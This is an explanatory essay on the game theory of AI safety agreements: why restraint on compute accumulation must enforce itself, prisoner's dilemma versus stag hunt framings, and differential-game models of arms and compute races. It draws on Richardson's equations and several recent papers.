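# Sustaining safety agreements in dynamic races to accumulate compute

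## Why an agreement between rivals has to enforce itself

In a safety agreement, AI developers, which can be companies or states, each promise to hold back part of their work as long as the others do too. They might limit how much computing hardware ("compute") each side buys, how large a training run each side uses to produce a new model, or how fast models improve overall. They would accept such limits because they share a risk, at worst that people lose control of a very capable system. Whether they would keep the promise is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strategists applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence long before they applied it to AI.

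At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said they would favour going slower. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies worldwide were willing. He answered, "I think so." On a separate panel, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was on the same panel and also wished for a slower pace. The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable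 agreement" with them.

The condition recurred through the year. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators, and left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and then governments. By November he was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still asked for legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

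In the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the second country's participation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. During a pause, a country stops capability research and any adoption of AI that would add to its capability, but continues safety work. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without the follower overtaking it, but the two countries can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to arrive ends the other's dangerous takeoff period. If the follower's takeoff runs its course regardless, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause.

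Inside one country, courts can enforce contracts and a legislature can bind every firm, which is the route Amodei's November essay takes. No authority can do the same for an agreement between the United States and China. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and each country holds a veto in the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the same Davos meeting that the world had entered "intensifying great power rivalry". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* set his words beside the executives' plea for help. Amodei proposed to avoid needing an agreement with China by denying it advanced chips. That would leave a competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was confident the two of them could work out.

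An agreement between great powers therefore has to enforce itself: each side must expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and payoffs, numbers that measure how well each player does under every combination of choices. Here the players are two rivals, A and B, who have agreed to restrain their compute buildup. Each can comply or cheat, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

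| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cheating is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, and signing a treaty does not make it one if the payoffs in the table stay the same.

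The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter loses by cheating on a faithful partner and would chase a hare only for fear that the other hunter will.

One change turns the first game into the second. Suppose that racing, by one side or by both, brings a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves each of them at −15. Cheating on a complier now yields 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 15 = 2, and the same sum for the other cells gives this:

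| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −2.25, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, −2.25 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Mutual compliance is now a Nash equilibrium, because when the other side complies, complying yields 3 and cheating yields 2. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium too, because a side that complies alone faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the race. If the disaster has a payoff of −15, cheating on a complier becomes the better choice again when the risk falls below 10%.

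People disagree about which payoff table describes an AI race. Transformer said that the Davos executives had admitted to being in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do so unilaterally. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, starts from the same game, played once between the United States and China. In that game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This view rests on the belief that the winner takes nearly everything. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump said, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's announced roadmap to superintelligence,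 backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

Others argue that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, because racing raises the danger of great-power war and of losing control for everybody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, credits this argument to Katzke and Futerman, and separately to Young. In its own model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and the harm from an uncontrolled system can exceed the value of winning. When that harm is low relative to the winner's advantage, both race, and this range includes the prisoner's dilemma. When it is higher, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race. When it is highest, both pause without needing any assurance. The model also has an asymmetric case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

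*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar division for two firms. It models the risk of disaster as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. (At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is about 82%.) The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. When it is low compared with the profit from advancing further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When it is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, because a firm that stops alone gives up profit while its rival keeps advancing and raising the hazard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper, also finds a middle range of risk in which racing and careful pacing can both be equilibria.

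Much of the evidence in this dispute is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Nobody will slow down alone in either table, so Transformer's reading of the executives fits a stag hunt just as well. The think tank's warning is also a reason not to stop alone. The games differ in whether a side would cheat on a rival that it knew to be complying. If Hassabis is taken at his word, he would not, which makes his game a stag hunt. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would give Chang the same answer, because it also gains from talking the other side into a pause.

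On payoffs, the stag-hunt view is better reasoned, but its numbers are rather weak. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% chance of catastrophe from surveys of researchers' opinions, and they concede that a moratorium currently seems to have limited prospects. Root's position is closer to theirs than his starting point suggests, because conditions for cooperation can appear when he adds cumulative existential risks to his model. They disagree mainly about how large the risk is and how much winning is worth, both of which can change. If the risk rises as systems grow more capable, as Fudenberg and Koh assume it may, a race can begin as a prisoner's dilemma and later become a stag hunt.

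The players, though, act on the risk they believe in. Suppose A accepts the second table, while B thinks the danger is imaginary and accepts the first. B will cheat whatever A does. A knows this, and its best reply to cheating is to cheat too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to bring back the race, however worried the other is. This is a good reason to ask whether an agreement could survive in the prisoner's dilemma, where fear of disaster does not help sustain it.

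### Playing the game more than once

Rivals who build compute over many years face this choice repeatedly, so if one side cheats today, the other can punish it later. Suppose the two play the game in the first table every period, with no known end. Each applies a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of payoff received a period later, so a δ close to 1 means patience. Both adopt the harshest simple rule, which is to comply until someone cheats and then cheat forever. Game theorists call this grim punishment.

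A player that always complies collects 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player that cheats collects 5 once and 1 in every period afterwards, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction's numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and its denominator is the difference between the cheater's payoff in its best period and its payoff under punishment. A harsher punishment increases that difference, so less patient players can sustain restraint.

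A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects it to be carried out. If a state threatens to bomb its rival's data centres over the smallest breach but would be unwilling to fight the war that followed, the rival can ignore the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs. It is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy after any history, including histories in which someone has already cheated. Grim punishment meets this condition here because a side that expects its rival to cheat for ever does best by cheating too.

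The threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet at ordinary discount rates. The discount rate r is how fast a player marks down future payoffs, and over a period of length T it gives δ = e^(−rT). At 10% a year with yearly periods, δ is about 0.90. It falls to 0.5 only when a period lasts about seven years, so a cheater would enjoy its gain for seven years before any punishment began. A hazard that both players face whatever they do works like extra discounting, because a player who is gone can't receive later payoffs. With r still at 10%, the hazard would have to reach roughly 59% a year to bring yearly δ down to 0.5.

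There are reasons to doubt that restraint is as easy as these figures suggest. Patience makes compliance possible but not certain, because cheating in every period remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ. The result also requires that there be no known last period. If both sides know which period is the last, both cheat in it, because no later punishment can deter them. Since they will cheat in the last period anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter cheating in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Developers who believe in a finish line, after which the winner's lead is permanent, are close to this situation. In Root's model, adding repeated play makes the competition worse.

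### What a breach leaves behind

The repeated game has a deeper flaw as a model of competition over compute, because it gives the players the same choices and payoffs each period, whatever they did before. A developer that spends a year secretly building data centres still has them when its rival finds out. Data centres are a stock, meaning a quantity that past investment has built up and that persists, though it may wear out or become obsolete. The cheater therefore has a head start in the race that follows the breach.

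Suppose the cheater's lead adds one unit to its payoff in each period of the punishment, raising it from the 1 in the table to 2. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the lead adds two units, the cheater gets 3 under punishment, the same as under the agreement, and the threshold rises to 1. No player who discounts the future at all can meet that threshold, and grim punishment has no harsher stage.

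The punisher must also now race from behind, and it may prefer a new agreement that leaves the cheater's gains in place. A rival that foresees this has less to fear from the original threat. But the persistence of stocks does not always favour the cheater. Data centres take time to build, so a breach brings little advantage in its first months, and a side that notices early can respond before the gap grows. If hardware ages quickly, the lead shrinks unless the cheater keeps spending. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on how much compute each side holds when the breach is discovered, so no single value of δ determines whether the agreement holds.

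## Compute accumulation as a differential game

To predict how much compute each side will hold when a breach is discovered, a model has to track their stocks over time. A differential game does this in continuous time. The players' choices change one or more stocks, and their payoffs depend on the size of those stocks. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) traces the theory to military problems of the early 1950s in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Games in which both sides can lose, as they can in a compute race, followed in the late 1960s. Economists now use the same mathematics to study natural resources, factories, pollution and knowledge.

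We first consider rivals who have no agreement. An agreement would prevent the race between them, and returning to that race is the obvious punishment for breaking the agreement.

For two countries the game has few parts. Each country has a stock K of installed compute, in whatever units are convenient. Its investment u is the amount it adds per year, and d is the rate at which existing compute wears out or becomes obsolete. So

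change in K per year = u − d × K.

A country with 10 units and d = 0.2 has to add 2 units a year to keep its stock constant. The cost of building rises more than in proportion to the amount built, because chips, grid connections and construction crews run short when a country builds quickly. The flow payoff is what a country gets per year, given both stocks and its own spending. Each country chooses its investment over time to maximize its total flow payoff, with future payoffs discounted at the rate r.

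### From Richardson's equations to governments that choose

The first mathematical models of arms races had stocks but no choices. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. If x and y are the arms of two hostile nations, his equation for the first nation is

change in x per year = k × y − α × x + g,

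and the second nation has an equation of the same form. The coefficient k measures how strongly a nation reacts to its rival's arms. The "fatigue" coefficient α measures how far its own arms, and the expense of them, hold back further building. The constant g stands for grievances that have nothing to do with arms. If both nations have the same coefficients and α is larger than k, their arms settle at g/(α − k) each. If k is larger, each build-up provokes a bigger one and arms grow exponentially.

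Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. This is weak evidence because, as Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, arms would also grow exponentially if each country's military industry pushed up spending at home and no country reacted to any other. Later researchers have found little sign of stable equations of Richardson's type in spending data. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

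A worse problem for anyone designing an agreement is that the states in these equations don't make decisions. Richardson himself said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) called the whole treatment a caricature. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, likewise criticises Richardson's states because they "react automatically". A treaty or a threat works, if it works at all, by changing what a government expects to gain from building, but the equations don't include expected gains. The meaning of α is also unclear. Smith notes that it could stand for fatigue, the speed at which a nation adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. A treaty might affect each of these differently.

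Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, modeled the governments behind Richardson's equations as decision-makers. According to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, Brito had already turned the model into a differential game in 1972, but his nations committed to a plan at the start, whereas those of Simaan and Cruz could observe each other's stocks. In *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, Simaan and Cruz also treated the race as a game in stages. They showed that if each nation's costs are quadratic and each plays its best response to the other, arms follow equations with the same structure as Richardson's. Quadratic costs matter because their derivatives are linear, so the best amount to build is a linear function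 of the two stocks.

An analyst can then calculate the coefficients from what each nation wants and what its weapons cost, and ask how a treaty would change them. Economists still build models this way. *Strategic Arms Accumulation as a Stochastic Differential Game* (Zou, 2025), written with rivals such as the United States and China in mind, adds sudden jumps in how threatened each side feels.

### Two countries without an agreement

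The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is simple enough to solve by hand. Two countries build compute, and each receives a flow payoff of

a × (own K − rival K) − h × (own K + rival K) − (c/2) × u².

The first term is rivalry, which adds *a* per year to a country's payoff for each unit of its lead and subtracts the same amount from the other country's. The second is shared harm, which subtracts *h* per year from each country's payoff for every unit of compute, whoever owns it. The third is the cost of building. Let *a* = 1, *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, with a discount rate *r* of 0.1 and depreciation *d* of 0.2 a year.

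Collecting the terms shows that each unit of a country's own compute adds a − h = 0.5 a year to its payoff, and each unit of its rival's compute subtracts a + h = 1.5 a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a payoff of nearly the same form, in which a state values its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. Here that coefficient would be 1.5/0.5 = 3.

**The value of one unit.** A newly installed unit yields 0.5 a year at first. After t years only a fraction e^(−0.2t) of it is left, and a payoff that far ahead counts for only e^(−0.1t) of a payoff today. Its contribution at that date is therefore 0.5 × e^(−0.3t). Adding up these contributions over the whole future gives

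v = (a − h)/(r + d) = 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67.

The same sum for a unit that the rival installs gives a loss of

w = (a + h)/(r + d) = 1.5/0.3 = 5.

**How much to build.** When a country invests at rate u, the last unit it adds costs c × u, which is the slope of the cost term. The country should keep adding until the last unit costs exactly what it is worth, so c × u = v, and

u = v/c ≈ 1.67 units a year.

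Each country does best to invest 1.67 a year whatever its rival does, so the race is a Nash equilibrium. The rival's compute harms the country, but the country cannot reduce that harm by building more, and the harm does not change the value of its own next unit of compute.

The current stocks do not appear in the result either, so if an accident destroyed half of one country's data centres, neither country would want to change its plan. Grosset (2014), in *A Note on Open Loop Nash Equilibrium in Linear-State Differential Games*, proves a general version of this for games with a fixed end date. If the payoffs and the stock's rate of change are both linear in the stock, an equilibrium plan remains an equilibrium from any stock the players might reach.

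In Richardson's terms, each country has a grievance of 1.67, a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and a reaction coefficient of zero. The two stocks still rise together, so an observer with only the spending figures could easily conclude that each country was arming in response to the other.

A country's compute stock grows until depreciation equals investment, which happens when 0.2 × K = 1.67, or K ≈ 8.3. Starting from zero, the stock reaches half that level in about three and a half years.

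If the two countries chose investment together to maximize the sum of their payoffs, they would invest nothing and let their existing compute wear out. A new unit of compute is worth 1.67 to its owner but lowers the other country's payoff by 5, so it would reduce the sum by 3.33 even if it were free. The rivalry terms cancel in the sum, because one country's lead is the other's deficit, but the shared harm counts twice. The joint policy resembles the moratorium on weapons that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw find in their model.

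A complete halt is best partly because compute in this example has no ordinary use, whereas real data centres earn money. If each unit earned its owner a further b per year, the joint gain from a unit would be b − 2h per year, so zero investment would remain best until b exceeded 1. Above that level, the countries would want to agree on a cap instead. In de Zeeuw's pollution game, emissions come from useful production, so cooperating countries keep polluting, but less than they would if each ignored the damage to the others.

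The benchmark is mutual restraint, in which neither country invests. Initial compute contributes the same amount to every outcome, so it drops out of the comparison. A country that races adds 1.67 units a year, each worth 1.67 to it, for a total of 2.78. Building them costs half of 1.67², or 1.39, which leaves a net gain of 1.39 a year. At a discount rate of 0.1, a payment that continues forever is worth ten times its yearly amount, so a country gains about 14 from a breach if its rival never responds.

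If the rival races too, its 1.67 units a year do damage worth 5 each, or 8.33 in total. Subtracting the 1.39 leaves a loss of 6.94 a year, and racing forever costs each country about 69. A country that holds back while its rival races loses the full 8.33 a year, or about 83. A's payoff again comes first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −83, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, −83 | −69, −69 |

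This is a prisoner's dilemma for any positive h smaller than a. Once h reaches a, a country's own compute is worth nothing to it, and both countries stop building without any agreement. No choice of parameters makes the example a stag hunt, because a country's reason to build never depends on whether its rival is building.

Of the 69 that each country loses, about 56 is shared harm and 14 is the cost of building, and neither gains a lead to offset these losses. The race would be wasteful even without shared harm. With h = 0, each country doubles its investment to 3.33 a year and still gains no lead, so it loses the full cost of building, about 56.

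In the repeated game, patience only made restraint easier to sustain, but here it raises investment. If r falls from 0.1 to 0.05, v rises to 2 and so does investment, because a patient country cares more about the later benefits of its data centres. *Short-term versus long-term military planning* (Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler, 2009) found a similar effect in a model of how Israel and Syria would arm. Each government could plan five years at a time, ignoring the security its weapons would provide afterwards, or plan for the whole period from the start. Each did better by planning for the whole period, whatever the other did. But when both did so, Israel's discounted payoff was 31.1, against 37.5 if both had planned five years at a time, and Syria's was 7.9, against 10.3. These payoffs are outputs of a model, but the reason behind them is general. Weapons keep providing security for years, so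 a planner who counts those years buys more of them, and so does the rival.

### Where a unit of compute is not always worth the same

The example is easy to solve because it assumes that one more unit of compute is always worth 1.67 to a country. Real AI competition probably violates this strong assumption in several ways.

Harm in the example is a steady yearly loss, whereas a disaster that ended the game would take away every later payoff, including the winner's. How much a country stood to lose would then depend on how well it was doing, and a rival's building could change that country's incentive to build by raising the risk. That would make stag hunts possible again. The speed of the build-up may matter too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, half of the risk at full speed comes from having powerful models in use, and the other half from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet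 knows. In the example, harm depends only on the size of the stocks.

It also makes a one-unit lead worth as much to a country far ahead as to one far behind. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that in a commercial market, a competitor's AI capital lowers the value of a firm's own because the firm loses market share. The firm then has less reason to invest as its rival pulls ahead, which is the opposite of the reaction in Richardson's model.

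Military rivals have other reasons to care about who leads. In Fearon's model, states can attack as well as build, and two equal states arm until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built nothing. If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, they stop at two units each. The next unit is worth a great deal just below that point and very little above it. The compute example has no such stopping point because nobody in it can attack or sabotage anyone. Its stocks level off only because hardware wears out.

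In the example, the thousandth unit of compute is as useful as the first, but returns may rise if AI speeds up AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that, at any given level of capability, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. Better models make up for this, because research becomes ten times as productive as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of that advance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. The paper takes the growth of compute as given, doubling every six months, so it does not explain why countries invest as they do.

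If returns rise like this, a small early lead can grow by itself. According to Smith's summary, Brito and Intriligator argued in 1999 that increasing returns should end the use of Richardson-style models, because the same rivals could settle at either a high or a low level of arms. They thought arms control might help move rivals from the high level to the low one. They also expected the stronger side to become more dominant in its chosen technology, which would give the weaker side a reason to compete by other means.

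## Fixed plans and plans that respond to the rival's stock

In the two-country example, each government builds 1.67 units of compute a year whatever its rival holds, so it would gain nothing by watching the rival. But when the value of a unit depends on the rival's stock, the outcome of the race depends on what each government can observe and how it may react.

Game theorists classify strategies by the information they use. An open-loop strategy fixes a player's investment path at the start, as a function of time alone. A Markov strategy sets investment based on the current stocks, regardless of how they came about. A history-dependent strategy may use the whole record of past stocks and actions.

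Suppose A and B each hold 10 units and agree to stop building. Depreciation should leave each with about 8 units a year later, but A finds that B still has 10. B may have finished a data centre just before the agreement took effect, which A missed in its first count, or B may have built it afterwards, in breach of the agreement.

If A follows an open-loop strategy, it carries on with its plan in both cases. If it follows a Markov strategy, it can react to B's extra units, but it must react the same way to the early start and the breach, because the stocks are the same. Only a history-dependent strategy lets A overlook the early start and punish the breach. For that strategy, inspectors have to find out when B built its data centre as well as how much compute B has.

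Open-loop plans that are best replies to each other may stop being so after an unforeseen shock to the stock, as Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) point out in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*. The linear two-country example is an exception, but in general open-loop strategies suit only governments that cannot see each other's stocks or cannot change a programme once it has begun. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, by contrast, each player's rule is a best reply to the others' rules from any stocks the game might reach.

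### Why watching a rival can reduce arms

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw compared the two kinds of strategy in a model of the Cold War. The West is a market economy whose government pays for weapons with taxes, and the East is a planned economy with the same technology and preferences. People on both sides care about consumption, leisure and security. Security depends on the difference between the two weapon stocks, so equal increases leave everyone as safe as before, but with less consumption and leisure.

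Cooperating governments that gave equal weight to both populations would agree on a moratorium on new weapons, but each would then gain by breaking it to get a lead. Without cooperation, governments arm less if they can observe and respond to each other's weapon stocks than if each follows a fixed plan. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw add in their 1990 version that welfare is also higher when governments respond in this way.

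A small change to the two-country example reproduces this result. Leave out the shared harm, and suppose that each further unit of lead is worth a little less than the one before, so that a country's flow payoff is

(own K − rival K) − 0.04 × (own K − rival K)² − ½ × u².

A country that is level with its rival gains 1 a year from an extra unit of lead. This gain falls to zero at a lead of 12.5 units, which is therefore the lead the country would like to have. The discount rate is still 0.1 and depreciation is still 0.2.

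With fixed plans and equal starting stocks, each country values a new unit at 1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 3.33 and builds 3.33 units a year. If both can observe stocks, solving the model gives the rule

u = 2.5 + 0.1 × (rival K − own K).

Two countries that stay level then build only 2.5 units a year, and their stocks settle at 12.5 units each, compared with 16.7 under fixed plans. Neither country leads in either case, so the entire difference in payoffs comes from the cost of building. That cost, added up over the future, falls from about 56 to about 31 for each country.

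The second term of the rule leads each country to buy less, because each knows that the other will respond. When A buys one more unit, B falls behind and builds an extra 0.1 units a year for as long as the gap is one unit. A's advantage therefore shrinks by 30% a year, 20% from depreciation and 10% from B's response. A new unit is now worth 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 to A.

Observing the rival's stock makes no difference if security rises linearly with the lead, as in the original two-country example. It also makes no difference if neither country wants a lead, because both then stop buying weapons anyway.

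Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that a treaty should allow countries to observe each other's weapons. This supports inspections even where nobody has promised restraint, though it depends on the shape of the payoffs. They also say that subgame perfection rules out threats that rely on memory. Strictly, the restriction to strategies that depend only on current stocks rules them out, since grim punishment relies on memory and can be subgame perfect.

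### Why it can also make competition fiercer

In markets, observing a rival's stock can have the opposite effect. Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, studied two firms that build production capacity over time. Each invests less when its rival's capacity is larger, because a market that the rival already supplies offers less profit. Each firm therefore builds early, so that its rival will see the capacity and expand less. As a result, both end up with more capacity than if each had committed to a plan at the start.

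*Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) puts the arms model and the capacity model into one framework. In its numerical example of capacity competition, each firm ends up with 10 units if the two act as a cartel, 12.5 if they follow fixed plans and 13.06 if they respond to each other's stocks. The extra competition harms the firms but benefits their customers.

He also proved that, for two identical players with quadratic payoffs and rules that are linear in the stocks, the direction of the effect depends on whether a larger rival stock raises or lowers the value of a player's own next unit. If it raises that value, as it does for a country that has fallen behind in an arms race, each player responds to a build-up by building more. Both foresee this and hold back, so the long-run stocks are closer to the cooperative level than under fixed plans. If it lowers that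 value, each player responds to a build-up by building less. This rewards building first, so the long-run stocks are further from the cooperative level than under fixed plans. If it has no effect on that value, observing the rival's stock makes no difference.

The abstract of *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* reports another case in which observation makes things worse. Players who share a natural resource conserve more of it under fixed plans than when they respond to how much is left.

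Letting rivals see each other's AI compute could slow the race or speed it up. A public count of chips should make two states more cautious if they mainly fear falling behind. But if two companies mainly compete for customers, the same count could lead each to announce huge data centres to scare the other off. Real developers probably have both motives, so transparency alone may not slow the race.

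### A stock can serve as memory

So far, the countries have had no agreement. A Markov strategy can also support an agreement, even though it ignores past actions, because the current stock can show that a country has built more compute.

In the original two-country example, with shared harm included, suppose both countries start with zero compute and follow a rule of investing nothing while both stocks are zero and otherwise racing at 1.67 units a year. If both comply, the stocks remain at zero and each country's payoff is 0. If B builds anything, its stock becomes positive and A starts to race. A doesn't need to remember the breach, because B's compute is still there. The race that follows lowers B's payoff by about 69.

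The threat is credible because building 1.67 units a year is each country's best choice once the stocks are positive. A responds the moment B builds, so B has no head start to gain from. Even a very impatient government would therefore comply. The unconditional race is still an equilibrium, so the two governments have to agree on which rule to follow.

The rule works only while the stock is a reliable record, and there are several ways for it to fail.

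Depreciation can erase the evidence that B built compute. In the example, one unit shrinks to 0.14 units after ten years, which a rough count might well record as zero. If A inspects only occasionally, B could also build a cluster, train a model on it and scrap the hardware before the next inspection. B's compute stock would be back at zero, so under the rule A would keep restraining itself, even though B would still have the model.

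B might also scrap its new data centre as soon as A reacted. If A had not yet built anything, both stocks would return to zero and the punishment would end before it had done B much harm. Jaakkola and Wagener note that a threat tied to a stock is credible only if no player can restore the stock to its earlier level alone, or if none would want to. Fudenberg and Tirole described such threats in 1983 and met this condition by assuming that firms could not reverse their investments.

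Countries can also reach the same stocks with or without cheating. If the first count missed an old university cluster, the rule would start a race, as it would after a deliberate breach. This problem is small when countries start from zero, because any compute they have must have been built since then. Countries that start with 10 units each and agree to let them wear out will pass through many different stocks without cheating. They could also use the date, and compare each stock with what depreciation should have left. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) includes rules that also use the date among Markov strategies. But if A found B with 10 units when it expected 8, it still could not tell from the date and the stocks whether B had started early or cheated.

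### Rules that switch abruptly

A stranger problem with the rule comes from treating time as continuous. Suppose that both countries start racing on the first day. At every later moment their stocks are positive, so the rule requires them to race. They break it only at the first instant, and investment at a single instant adds nothing to a stock. Racing from the start is therefore as consistent with the rule as staying at zero for ever, and so is waiting seven years and then racing.

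Fudenberg and Koh give a similar example. Two firms race except when their capability exactly equals a rising safety threshold, when they slow to the threshold's pace. Once they reach the threshold, they can follow it or race past it, and both paths fit the rule. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) studies firms that cannot undo their investments and also reports that intuitively appealing strategies often fail to imply a unique outcome.

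An abrupt rule can also leave the stock with no possible path. Suppose a country lets its stock rise by 3 units a year whenever it is below 10 and fall by 1 unit a year whenever it is at or above 10. The stock cannot stay at 10, because the rule requires it to fall there, but it cannot fall below 10 either, because the rule then requires it to rise. Jaakkola and Wagener use a standard remedy, named after the mathematician Filippov, in which the country is assumed to switch a little late, so that the stock moves up and down in a narrow band around 10. It spends a quarter of the time rising and three-quarters falling. As the band shrinks to nothing, the stock settles at 10, and the country's payoff is the average over the two actions, weighted by those shares of time.

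Alternating between fast and slow building costs more than building steadily at the same average rate. With depreciation of 0.2, the country builds 5 units a year while its stock is rising and 1 while it is falling, for an average of 2. If building u units a year costs ½ × u² a year, alternating costs an average of 3.5 a year, while building steadily at 2 units a year would cost 2.

Earlier economists mostly avoided the problem in one of two ways, and Jaakkola and Wagener object to both. Some allowed only continuous rules. But the best reply to such a rule often has a jump, for instance at a stock where a player is indifferent between raising and lowering it, so a player might have no best reply among the permitted rules. Others allowed jumps but excluded any combination of rules that left the path undefined. The strategies open to one player then depend on what the others choose at the same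 moment, which a non-cooperative game does not allow. Jaakkola and Wagener allow rules with a finite number of jumps and define the path and payoffs for every combination. They prove that a player then has exactly one best reply to almost any set of rules the others might use.

Whether the zero-compute rule works depends on the convention for calculating payoffs where a rule's prescription jumps. Jaakkola and Wagener use what the rule prescribes just to either side of the jump, so a prescription that applies at a single point has no effect. Extending their convention to two stocks makes "invest nothing at zero, otherwise race" equivalent to "always race". Fudenberg and Koh keep the prescription at the exact point and value a pair of rules by the best path consistent with that pair, which preserves restraint. An agreement between real governments shouldn't depend on which convention is used.

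A sturdier rule would make the punishment grow with the size of the excess. Jaakkola and Wagener find equilibria of this kind in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's 1992 climate model, in which five equal powers emit carbon into one shared stock and each bases its emissions on the size of that stock. Earlier work had concentrated on the equilibrium with linear rules, in which everyone emits less as the stock rises. This gives each power a reason to emit more, because the others will partly offset its emissions by cutting their own. Compared with ignoring the damage altogether, the linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the gain from full cooperation, while the best Markov equilibria achieve between 80% and 100%.

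In the best equilibrium from a starting stock of 0.5 trillion tonnes, the powers emit heavily for 13 years, until the stock reaches 0.61 trillion. Each then cuts its emissions at once to 0.12 billion tonnes a year, just enough to replace what natural processes remove. If anyone pushes the stock higher, all of them emit more, a little at first and then much more. In a similar equilibrium plotted in the paper, such a push would make the stock drift from 0.6 to 3.7 trillion tonnes. Each power complies to avoid that drift. The path is also well defined, because the response to a tiny excess is tiny.

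These results qualify the earlier answer about when observation helps, because Figuières's test applies to linear rules. In the climate model, the linear rules reward a power that pollutes and the best rules penalize it, even though the payoffs are the same in both cases. The players' expectations of each other can therefore matter as much as the payoffs. Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that climate negotiators should see their task as choosing a good equilibrium, and that a sharp cut at an agreed threshold may hold better than a gradual reduction. But expectations can also lead to bad equilibria, and the model has some in which everyone pollutes once the stock is high because no power could bring it down alone.

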